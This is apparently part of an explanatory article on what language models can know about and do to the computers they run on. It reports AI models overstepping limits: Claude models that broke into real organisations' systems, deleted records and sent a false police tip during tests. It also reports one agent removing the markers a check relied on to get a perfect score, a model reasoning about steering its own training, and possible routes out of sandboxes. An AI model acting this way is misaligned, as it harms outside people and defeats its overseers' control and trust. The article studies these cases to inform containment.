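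A low success rate with no false alarms is better evidence than it might seem, but an injection could simply make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it didn't say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to notice a thought only so that it could talk about dust. When a different version of the prompt let it name any concept if it noticed nothing, it still succeeded 18% of the time.

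Failures were more common than successes. The model usually didn't detect weak injections, and strong ones could garble its text. In one case, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept appeared in the answer even though the model reported nothing unusual.

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the word, the model more often answered that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared,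 which is the route that Ameisen and colleagues describe.

Later studies are mixed on how much these results mean. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Hahami and colleagues in which injections made models more likely to answer yes, contrary to Lindsey's control, and work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying it. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which light extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and correct identification to 71.2%, with no false alarms. A model's weak performance without such training may therefore understate what its network can learn to report.

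Even a high score would not mean that the model has a general view of its own activity. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is a set of narrow mechanisms, one of which might detect activations that don't fit the context. Rubin and colleagues' probe, a simple classifier, can find the altered sentence almost every time, which suggests that a model doesn't need much self-knowledge to find it either.

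### Changing activations on request

Some researchers have asked whether models can control their activations as well as report them. The usual method comes from neurofeedback, in which a person watches a score computed from their brain activity and learns to change it.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted this for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They chose a direction in a model's activations, such as one that separates moral from immoral behaviour, and labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations fell along it. After showing the model up to 256 labelled sentences, they asked it to label a new one or to produce activations that matched a given label.

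The models learned to do both, to some extent. They labelled sentences best when the direction had a clear meaning, but stayed well below the theoretical best. To test control, Ji-An and colleagues measured how far apart the activations were when the model aimed for each label. The separation was clear when the model wrote its own sentence and much smaller when the researchers supplied one.

A model that seems to control its own activations may only be choosing different words. If it has seen kind sentences labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0, it can write another kind sentence, and its activations will change because the words have changed. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by making models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score without being told the scoring rule. In one set of tests, the activations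 drifted towards "positive" whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, real control was small and inconsistent.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) tested newer models with 42 scores, most of which had no obvious connection to the text. When the models could choose their sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved scores computed from its own activations by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But it moved scores computed from other models' activations by similar amounts, so it was probably good at finding sentences that scored well.

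When the sentence was fixed, seven of the ten models showed no control over their scores. The other three, including Gemma-4-31B, had scores that differed by up to two points depending on whether they were told to raise or lower them. The comparison included sessions with random scores to account for drift. The effect was very small but consistent, and the wording of the sentence can't explain it.

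Models may find it easier to report their activations than to control them. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes replacing part of a model's internal state with a state that encoded a competing belief, while keeping the text the same. The model's report often changed to match the new belief, which could not have happened if the model relied only on the text.

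Models also do better when the instruction names a concept. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and in every model the activation pattern for aquariums was stronger than when the instruction was *not* to think about them. The word "aquariums" gives the network a clue to what should change, which a score alone does not.

### The part that a model can put into words

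Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that a division similar to one in the human brain has emerged in Claude. People can describe and deliberately use some of their brain activity, such as a plan to go shopping, but most of it, such as the control of posture, goes on without their noticing.

The researchers used a tool they call the J-lens to look for the reportable part. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the tool measures the average effect of activations on what the model eventually writes, across many contexts. If pushing the activations slightly in one direction tends to make the word "rabbit" more likely later, that direction is the pattern for "rabbit". The pattern can be active even when the model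 doesn't write the word.

The researchers call the set of these patterns the J-space. They report that Claude can describe its contents, change them on request and use them to reason silently, while most of its other processing is much less accessible. The finding about silent reasoning is more informative than the one about description, which follows partly from the method. A search for patterns that affect later words will tend to find patterns a model can put into words.

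In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the J-space and the workspace their theory proposes for the human brain. They note that the J-space occupies a band of middle layers. This position would be useful because earlier layers can form concepts and later layers can use them.

The J-space may also explain Haiku's mistake about carrying. "Carry the 1" is a familiar phrase, but no common word means "a total somewhere near 92", so the rough estimate may be part of the processing that Claude can't easily describe. This is speculative, because Anthropic traced the sum with a different method, more than a year before it published the J-lens.

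### Activations, weights and hardware

All these experiments concern the network's activations or the habits it learned in training. The evidence on activations doesn't extend to questions about the network's weights or the hardware it runs on.

A model's weights affect every answer, but the model can't read their values during a forward pass. When the models in Plunkett and colleagues' study described how much ceiling height influenced a choice, they were describing an effect of their weights, not the stored numbers.

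A model almost certainly couldn't recite its weights from memory. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each would have to reproduce 128 billion bits, but it can memorise only about 29 billion, by Morris and colleagues' estimate. To quote one of its weights, a model needs a program that opens the weights file and prints the number.

Hardware state is further away still. A grounded report has to change when the state changes, so the state must affect the activations in some way. Three examples differ in this respect:

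- **Memory address.** The serving software can load the same weights into a different part of memory, and every activation stays the same. The network has nothing from which to work out the address.
- **Chip temperature.** A hot chip may slow down, but as long as it works correctly it computes the same numbers. A forward pass contains no clock, so the model can't detect the delay.
- **Chip type.** Different chips can round differently, which leaves a faint trace in the activations. A model might learn to recognise that trace if someone trained it on examples labelled by chip. Batch size also affects rounding, however, which would make the trace harder to read.

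The experiments in this section did not test any of these. The closest they came was *sampling temperature*, a software setting unrelated to heat that controls how random the choice of each token is. After the last layer has scored the possible tokens, the serving software divides the scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores two points higher, the software picks the higher-scoring one 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2.

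The model's scores are divided by the temperature after the forward pass has finished, so the temperature is not among the activations that produced them and shows only in which tokens come out. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) nevertheless describes Google's Gemini correctly judging its temperature from a sentence it had just written about elephants. A strange sentence suggests a higher temperature than a dull, factual one.

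Another reader could make the same guess. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared models' judgements of their own temperature with judgements by other models. Neither were more accurate than chance, and models had no advantage with their own text. Aoki and colleagues add that when told to write a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature regardless of the real setting.

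A model could in principle estimate its temperature setting better than an outside reader could. Its earlier activations contain information about which tokens it favoured, and it could compare those with the tokens that the software picked. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" suggests that Claude Opus 4.1 makes a similar comparison when it says it didn't intend a word. The temperature tests give no evidence that models use such a comparison to estimate the temperature.

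### Where a model gets facts about its hardware

A model can still give a correct answer about its chip, because the fact can reach it as text. Most simply, a developer can write in the prompt that the model is running on a certain graphics card, and the model can repeat it.

A model can also learn about itself from its training text. Binder and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o stating that it is GPT-4o, which it probably learned from training or from its prompt. A model could learn what hardware its developer usually uses in the same way. But the developer may run identical copies of the weights on several types of chip, so an answer learned in training can't be right for every copy. The answer can also go out of date when the developer moves the model to new machines.

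A model with a suitable tool can run a system command and read the output as a person at the keyboard would. On a computer with Nvidia chips, `nvidia-smi` lists each chip's type and temperature. On a Linux machine, `lscpu` describes the main processor. In the standard version of Python, `id(x)` gives the memory address of the object `x`.

These commands describe the computer that runs them, which is often not the one that runs the model. In a sandbox like Anthropic's, `lscpu` would report the sandbox's processor, and `id(x)` would give an address in the sandbox's memory. The model could then confidently cite a real measurement as evidence that it runs on the sandbox's processor, and be wrong. If the model and the tool run on the same home computer, `nvidia-smi` can give the temperature of the chip running the model, though the reading will be slightly old by the time the model has written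 its answer.

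## Whether a model can change its own weights or code

A command such as `nvidia-smi` reads a chip's state without changing the model. To change itself, a model needs a way to write to its weights or to the program code around it. An ordinary chatbot has no such access, but researchers have built several systems that give a model some influence over its own weights or code.

### What changes during use

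The serving software loads the weights into the chip's memory once and from then on only reads them. While the model answers, each forward pass computes new activations, some of which the software saves so that attention can use them for later tokens, and each new token lengthens the context. When the conversation ends, the software can delete the saved activations and the context, and the weights are the same as before it began. One practical reason operators keep the weights fixed is that a single copy usually serves many users at once, so a change for one user would affect everybody's answers.

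A deployed model's weights are software, but they stay fixed during use because the serving software contains no instruction to change them. This differs from Hofstadter's picture of a mind as changeable software running on fixed hardware. The weights sit in ordinary writable memory, and training software overwrites them thousands of times. Whether a model can change its own weights therefore depends on which program has permission to write to them and how far the model's output determines what that program writes.

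### Learning from examples in the context

A model can pick up a new task within a conversation without any change to its weights. Given the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and then the input 4, a good model answers 12. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it looks a lot like training. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that an attention layer can give exactly the same answer as a step of training.

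Take a tiny model that multiplies its input by one weight, *w*, which starts at 0. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weight to reduce the error:

new *w* = *w* + *η* × (average of error × input),

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The errors on the two examples are 3 and 6, so the average is (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) ÷ 2 = 7.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the weight becomes 3, and the model answers 3 × 4 = 12.

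Attention can get the same answer directly from the examples. It scores each example by multiplying its input by the new input, which gives 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8. It then multiplies each score by that example's answer, averages the results and multiplies by the learning rate, which gives 0.4 × (4 × 3 + 8 × 6) ÷ 2 = 12. Both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order, but attention never stores a weight of 3. One step is enough here only because a learning rate of 0.4 happens to give the exact answer. Harder problems take several steps, which can be done by a stack of attention layers.

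Von Oswald and colleagues used a simplified form of attention without the softmax. When they trained one such layer on random problems of this kind, the resulting weights were equivalent to the ones they had worked out by hand. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *Learning without training*, that for any context, some change to the weights of the next MLP would have had the same effect on the output. Suppose attention passes 2 to a weight of 5 without the context and 3 with it. The output with the context is 5 × 3 = 15. A weight of 7.5 would have produced the same 15 from the original 2, so the context acts like an increase of 2.5 in the weight. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computation with the changed weight is "never performed on the hardware". The equivalent change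 also differs from token to token, so in general no single edited set of weights could replace the context exactly. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to more token positions and layers, but leaves models trained on language to later work.

It is doubtful whether real language models learn from examples by anything like gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99% of the weights in some attention tables to be zero, which is far from true of Meta's LLaMA. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples also gives the same result in any order, whereas language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. The second objection doesn't apply to methods that update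 after every example, and Shen and colleagues conclude only that the question is open. Even if a model does run a kind of training in its activations, the weights file stays the same and the result disappears with the context.

### Networks that change while they run

Some engineers have built networks whose weights change during use. In test-time training, the software treats the text the model is reading as training data. The motive, according to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), is that a model often has the evidence it needs in a long context but doesn't carry it forward reliably enough to use it.

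Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that reads about 1,000 tokens at a time and predicts each one from those before it. The software then adjusts the weights to improve those predictions and moves on to the next 1,000. Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the network's layers change, and each of those layers has a second MLP that stays fixed to protect what the model already knew. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain anything earlier only through the changed weights. The researchers also trained the initial weights to be a good starting point for these updates. In a small test, the updates hardly helped a network without that training.

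Given 128,000 tokens of text, a model with 3 billion weights predicted the text slightly better than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was very bad at finding specific details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens, it found the key 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. A model with the same short attention and no updates scored 7%, so updating its weights did not help the first model recall the key.

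In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) found the same pattern in downloadable models that nobody had trained for this. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights predicted each of the 98 test books better when the software took one training step after every 128 tokens. On a sample of 20 books, these steps helped more than letting the model attend to 32,000 tokens instead of 2,000. But on eight tests of reading and retrieval, the updates recovered none of the accuracy that models lost when Saka shortened the text they could attend to. The weights had adapted to a document's style and vocabulary but hadn't stored its facts.

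The method almost failed because of rounding. A typical update changed the weights by about one part in 10,000, which is usually too small a change for bfloat16 to represent, so Saka had to keep a second copy of the weights being updated in float32.

In these systems, the software takes the training steps, following a rule the designers chose. The model can't set the learning rate or decide which weights change. In Tandon and colleagues' design, the model has some indirect influence, because the software also trains on the text the model writes once there are enough new tokens to fill a batch.

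A self-referential weight matrix gives the network more control. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, revived an idea from the 1990s in which a table of weights produces the instructions for its own revision. For each input, the table produces an output along with:

- a key, which selects what to change;
- a query, which the table uses to look up a new value;
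- a learning rate, which sets how far to move towards that value.

If the current value is 2, the new value is 5 and the rate is 0.5, the stored value becomes 3.5. The weights that produce the keys, queries and rates are part of the same table, so the network can also change how it makes these updates.

The formula for the update stays fixed, though, and ordinary training sets the initial weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes these weights as encoding a "seed" procedure for self-modification. The benefit has been small so far. In one test, the task switched without warning from recognising handwritten characters to photographs. The self-referential network got 53.3% of the photographs right, compared with 50.4% for a similar network in which a fixed set of weights did the reprogramming.

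### A model that writes its own training data

These updates are usually temporary. Saka's software, for example, restored the original weights before each new document. A lasting change normally comes from a separate training program, and Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model write the data for one. They call the system SEAL. With a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion weights, one cycle works like this:

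1. A script gives the model a short factual passage and asks it to list the passage's implications. The model writes five different lists.
2. The script trains three copies of the model on each list, adjusting only a small set of added weights.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers.
4. The script repeats this for 50 passages and keeps the best list for each.
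5. It trains the original model on the 50 winning lists, so that the model learns to write more like them.

A cycle therefore needs 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 short training runs, which took about six hours on two of Nvidia's H100 chips. Zweiger and colleagues ran two cycles and then tested the model on new passages:

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
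| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before the two cycles | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, after the two cycles | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so most of the improvement came from how the training data presented the facts. The small model learned to write training data about as useful as GPT-4.1's. Its 0.7-point lead could easily be chance, since the test had only 974 questions. When Zweiger and colleagues applied several weight changes one after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages.

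A cruder method can do much more damage. Saka trained models repeatedly on sentences that stated facts. The models could then recall 30% of the facts in conversation, compared with 80% when the facts were in the context, and their scores on a standard set of school maths problems fell by 36 to 38 points. Saka avoided this damage by first having a model make a series of judgements with a conclusion in its context, then training it to make the same judgements without the conclusion. After training, the model did almost as well without the conclusion as it had with it, and its maths score didn't change.

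In SEAL, the script has permission to write to the weights, and the model only supplies text. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model's edit to itself could in principle be any program, but that SEAL restricts it to training data and a few settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. The script also needs questions with known answers to determine which list is best.

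### An agent that edits its own code

The software that turns a language model into an agent is ordinary code, which the model can read and edit much more easily than weights. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program called a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody managed to build a practical one. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results instead of a proof.

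*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that consists of a fixed language model and the code that controls its tools and working method. In each cycle, the system picks a parent agent from an archive of earlier versions. The parent creates a child by editing a copy of its own code, for example to improve how it views files. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as the best one, since a mediocre agent may have better descendants.

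After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the first agent made all the edits or when the system built only on the latest version. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

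The agent had permission to change its own code, but not the language model's weights or the program that kept the archive and picked the parents. Such limits matter because an agent can raise its score without getting better at its work. In a separate experiment, the score penalised agents that claimed to have used tools when they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

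Later systems let agents edit more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform.

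### Better software for training and running Gemini

A model can also improve the software that trains its successors. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to search for better programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the search to natural selection. The language model changes some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for further changes. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses.

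AlphaEvolve improved a routine that splits the large multiplications in Gemini's training into blocks that suit the chip. Google reported that the new version made this step 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the step had taken up about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also made part of the attention calculation up to 32.5% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

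These are modest percentages of very large totals. The changes did not alter the weights of the Gemini models that proposed them, and Google's engineers decided whether to use the new code. People also determined what counted as an improvement. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer has to supply the instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. This can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

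Agents can now write training code and run it, as one did for dimitrisp's small transformer computer. That transformer was a separate model, so training it didn't change the agent's own weights. To train a new version of itself, an agent would need a copy of its own weights and enough chips to train that copy, and somebody would then have to deploy the result.

### Influencing training from the inside

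A model may also be able to affect its weights while it is being trained. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its high-scoring attempts, so the model's actions help determine how its weights change. A model that took this into account could choose its actions for their effect on training.

Højmark and Newman (2026) work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they report that in some transcripts of standard tests, GLM-5.3 reasoned that a misaligned action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. The model took this into account in deciding what to do. The tasks didn't mention training, and the researchers had not tried to produce the behaviour.

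Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended and then pursue those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn rewards, which the model developed during reinforcement learning.

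Reasoning about how to affect its training is much easier for a model than actually affecting it. Højmark and Newman read transcripts of evaluations, which don't update the weights, so the transcripts can't show whether the strategy would have worked. To succeed, the model has to recognise when it is in training and know which behaviour earns the reward. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction. That model would follow the dangerous instructions and be penalised.

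Even a correct guess might not have the intended effect. The training software makes a whole successful response more likely, and the model can't choose which of its habits this strengthens. If the model behaves well only to protect some other goal, training might preserve that goal, or might gradually turn the good behaviour into a habit that replaces the goal. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure how a trait changes during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. No published measurement has so far shown that update-aware reasoning preserved anything in GLM-5.3.

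### Whether software finds it easy to improve itself

Sotala and other early writers expected self-improvement to be one of the main advantages of a digital mind. Part of their case is clearly right. People can copy a model's weights with a single command, change any of them with a few lines of code, and undo the change from a backup, none of which is possible with a brain.

The difficulty is identifying which change would help. The weights have no labels showing what they do, and experiments on introspection suggest that a model has little information about how they produce its answers. Models may choose badly even from a short list of options. In another SEAL experiment, a Llama model with a billion weights chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles, and only 20% of its choices led to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning raised this to 72.5%. A human-designed recipe scored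 100%, though the researchers had picked puzzles they knew could be solved with good settings.

A change that helps one model can harm another. The learning rate that worked best for two of Saka's models made a third worse on every book. It raised the error of a fourth, which fills in hidden tokens, from 9.3 to 41.6 on the first book.

The successful systems therefore rely on trial and error. Being software is an advantage here, because a script can train 750 copies of a model, keep the best results and lose only computing time, while nobody can try out 750 versions of a person's education. But trial and error needs a score that reflects what people want. Such a score is easy to define for a multiplication routine, because a program can time it and check its answers, but much harder to define for good judgement or honesty.

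SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine also used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models will probably propose better changes and waste fewer trials. They would still need a reliable way to tell which changes were improvements, and permission to apply them.

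## What this means for containing an AI system

Permissions also determine most of what an AI system can do to the computer it runs on. Nobody has shown that running on a computer gives a language model any control over it, but models misused their access to computers several times in 2026. Discussions about containing AI, which means limiting what a system can affect, often confuse the claim that an AI controls a computer because it runs on it with the claim that an AI skilled at programming can misuse a computer it has been given access to.

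The claims are easy to confuse because many programs control part of the machine they run on. A file manager can delete files because its programmers wrote code for that and the operating system allows it. A model's weights contain no such code. The model can write a command to delete a file, but another program has to run the command.

### What other software does with the output

A forward pass yields only scores, which the serving software turns into text. Suppose the text is `rm notes.txt`, a command that deletes a file on many computers. Its effect depends on where the software sends it:

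| Where the text goes | What happens |
|---|---|
| A chat window | The user sees 12 characters |
| A sandbox with its own files | The sandbox loses its copy of the file, if it has one |
| The user's computer, with the user's permissions | The user loses the file |
| The machine that stores the weights, with an administrator's permissions | The file disappears, and a similar command could delete the weights |

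The forward passes can be identical in all four cases, so the danger comes from the connection and the permissions.

People sometimes put this argument too simply, by saying that a model only outputs numbers. A computer virus is also only numbers until a program runs it. What matters is how other software interprets the numbers, and the argument needs at least four assumptions about that:

1. The serving software handles every possible output as data. No sequence of tokens, however strange, makes the software change its own instructions or run something it should only display.
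2. The weights file contains only weights. Some older file formats for models can also hold program code, which runs when the software loads the file.
3. The computation has no physical side effects that matter outside the chip.
4. No person or program acts on the text without checking it.

People often act on text without checking it. Someone who runs a model's code on their own computer does what a code tool would do, and a persuasive message can have an effect without any code. The file format is less of a worry when the concern is the model itself, because training sets only the numbers in the file. Any hidden code would have to come from whoever prepared it.

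### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what happened when Claude models had tools and an internet connection that they weren't supposed to have. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking ability by asking a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. In each run, a single model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, alternating between written reasoning and tool calls. The models had none of the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

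The models had internet access during testing, although their prompts stated that they did not. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Four models then broke into real organisations' systems.

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials that leaked from a system that installed it | It ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet |
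| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | It misread the evidence, and its decision to stop may have been lucky |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It knew the company was real but assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed the attack |
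| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | A preliminary review found this case no more severe than the others |

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model found credentials inside the exercise that happened to give it access to the real internet. It decided to publish its package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and spent most of the run trying to get an account there. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

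The methods were mostly ordinary. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first account of the incidents, which mentions weak passwords and services that didn't require a login.

In that first account, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Researchers showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run to a separate copy of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs only three times.

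Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. In all four break-ins, the models misused computers that a capable programmer could reach, and none of the break-ins resembled a program taking over the machine that runs it.

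The faulty set-up explains how these models got online, but not why they misused the connection. In a similar exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an outside policy analysis, adds that the model used social engineering, or manipulating people into helping. It therefore affected the world partly through people who acted on its text.

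### Less serious cases on ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers cases from other tests and from the company's own work. The models had tools that could reach live websites, and they used them in four unintended ways:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
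- getting around a restriction on data that required an access code or a fee;
- using link-shortening services, which give a web page a second address, to get around limits in the tool that fetched pages.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form with an invented sighting and sent it. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. In another, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there.

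Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It described most of them as forms of persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The link-shortening case is the closest to an escape from containment, because the model got around a limit engineers had placed on its tool. But it did so through an ordinary use of the tool, by giving it a different address.

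### Whether any model acted without a tool

None of these accounts describes a model affecting hardware except through a tool. In the break-ins, the models acted through tool calls, and in all the October cases they reached websites or servers the same way. Anthropic mentions an earlier case in which Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials using low-level access to running programs. This is closer to the hardware than filling in a web form, but the model still needed a tool that could run commands.

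Anthropic looked for incidents by searching transcripts. Its widest search covered about 481 million of them and began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. An effect that bypassed the model's tools might leave no such sign, so the search could have missed it. Still, the transcripts fully account for the known incidents, so explaining them doesn't require a route other than the tools.

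### Faults, physical effects and stronger systems

Serving software has faults. The three that Anthropic traced in 2025 only made Claude's answers worse, but a different fault might let an unusual output change what the software does. The model in that system would then be doing more than producing text.

A model is unlikely to learn to use such a fault by accident. It can learn this only if the fault changes the system's outputs, the training signal reflects the change, and the fault is stable. When a model trains by predicting existing text, no other program acts on its predictions, so a fault in the software that will later display or run its text can't affect the training signal.

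Reinforcement learning gives less protection. If a bug in the scoring program gives full marks to a certain odd answer, the bug can meet all three conditions, and training then makes the model more likely to write that answer. The bug responds to the tokens themselves, so reinforcement learning can specifically strengthen its use, which it doesn't do for rounding. But the model would learn to exploit only that particular program, which is much less than controlling the computer.

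Computation also has physical side effects, such as power use, heat, faint radio signals and variations in timing. The circuits that Layzell evolved picked up radio signals even though nobody had given them an aerial, so engineers may not always know every route into or out of a machine. But a forward pass contains no measurement of the chip's power use or radio signals, so the model can't find out whether a particular output changed them, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for doing so. A person with measuring equipment might learn something about the computation from these side effects, which would threaten secrecy but wouldn't give the model control.

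Code execution weakens both of these answers because it can provide feedback that a forward pass alone lacks. A program can read a clock or an error message, and the model can use the result to choose its next attempt. Thompson's search for a circuit took about 250,000 scored tests, which a program running one test a second could finish in about three days. Mythos 5 also kept trying, though much more slowly, when it went through email providers until it found one that PyPI hadn't blocked. Operators should therefore be less confident in a sandbox where a model can run code than in one where it can only output text.

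The most difficult objection is that a system far more capable than today's might work out a route in advance, using what it had learned about serving software from public code and manuals, and succeed at the first attempt. The three conditions don't cover this case, because they apply to effects that a system discovers by trial and error during training. Experiments on current models can't rule it out.

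Such a system would have to predict the exact version and settings of software it couldn't inspect, and it could act on that software only through its choice of tokens. These are serious practical difficulties, but they might not stop it, which is a good reason to leave a wide margin of safety, for example by keeping the most capable systems on physically separate networks. Even if the system succeeded, its control would come from exploiting a fault, not simply from running on the computer.

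### Permissions and connections

Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Containment should therefore start with network connections and the permissions of any account that a model's tools use. An operator should also keep those tools from writing to the model's weights or serving software, unless the system is meant to change them.

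Instructions are a weaker barrier than a firewall. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that the model should leave alone any system its task didn't name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A firewall blocks network traffic according to fixed rules, so it works equally well however many turns the model has taken.

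Falsely telling a model that it has no internet access may do harm. The false statement gave Mythos 5 a reason to interpret the real internet as part of the exercise. In further reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model mention that possibility much more often, but it still carried on about as often as before. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when the tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.

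A model's permissions are also hard to list in full, because it can find more of them as it works. Mythos 5 used credentials from the exercise to reach the internet and a security company's credentials to reach that company's database. In one of the October cases, it found working access codes in the settings file of a local government's property map. An operator therefore has to consider what a model could reach with everything it might find, as well as with the permissions it has at the start.

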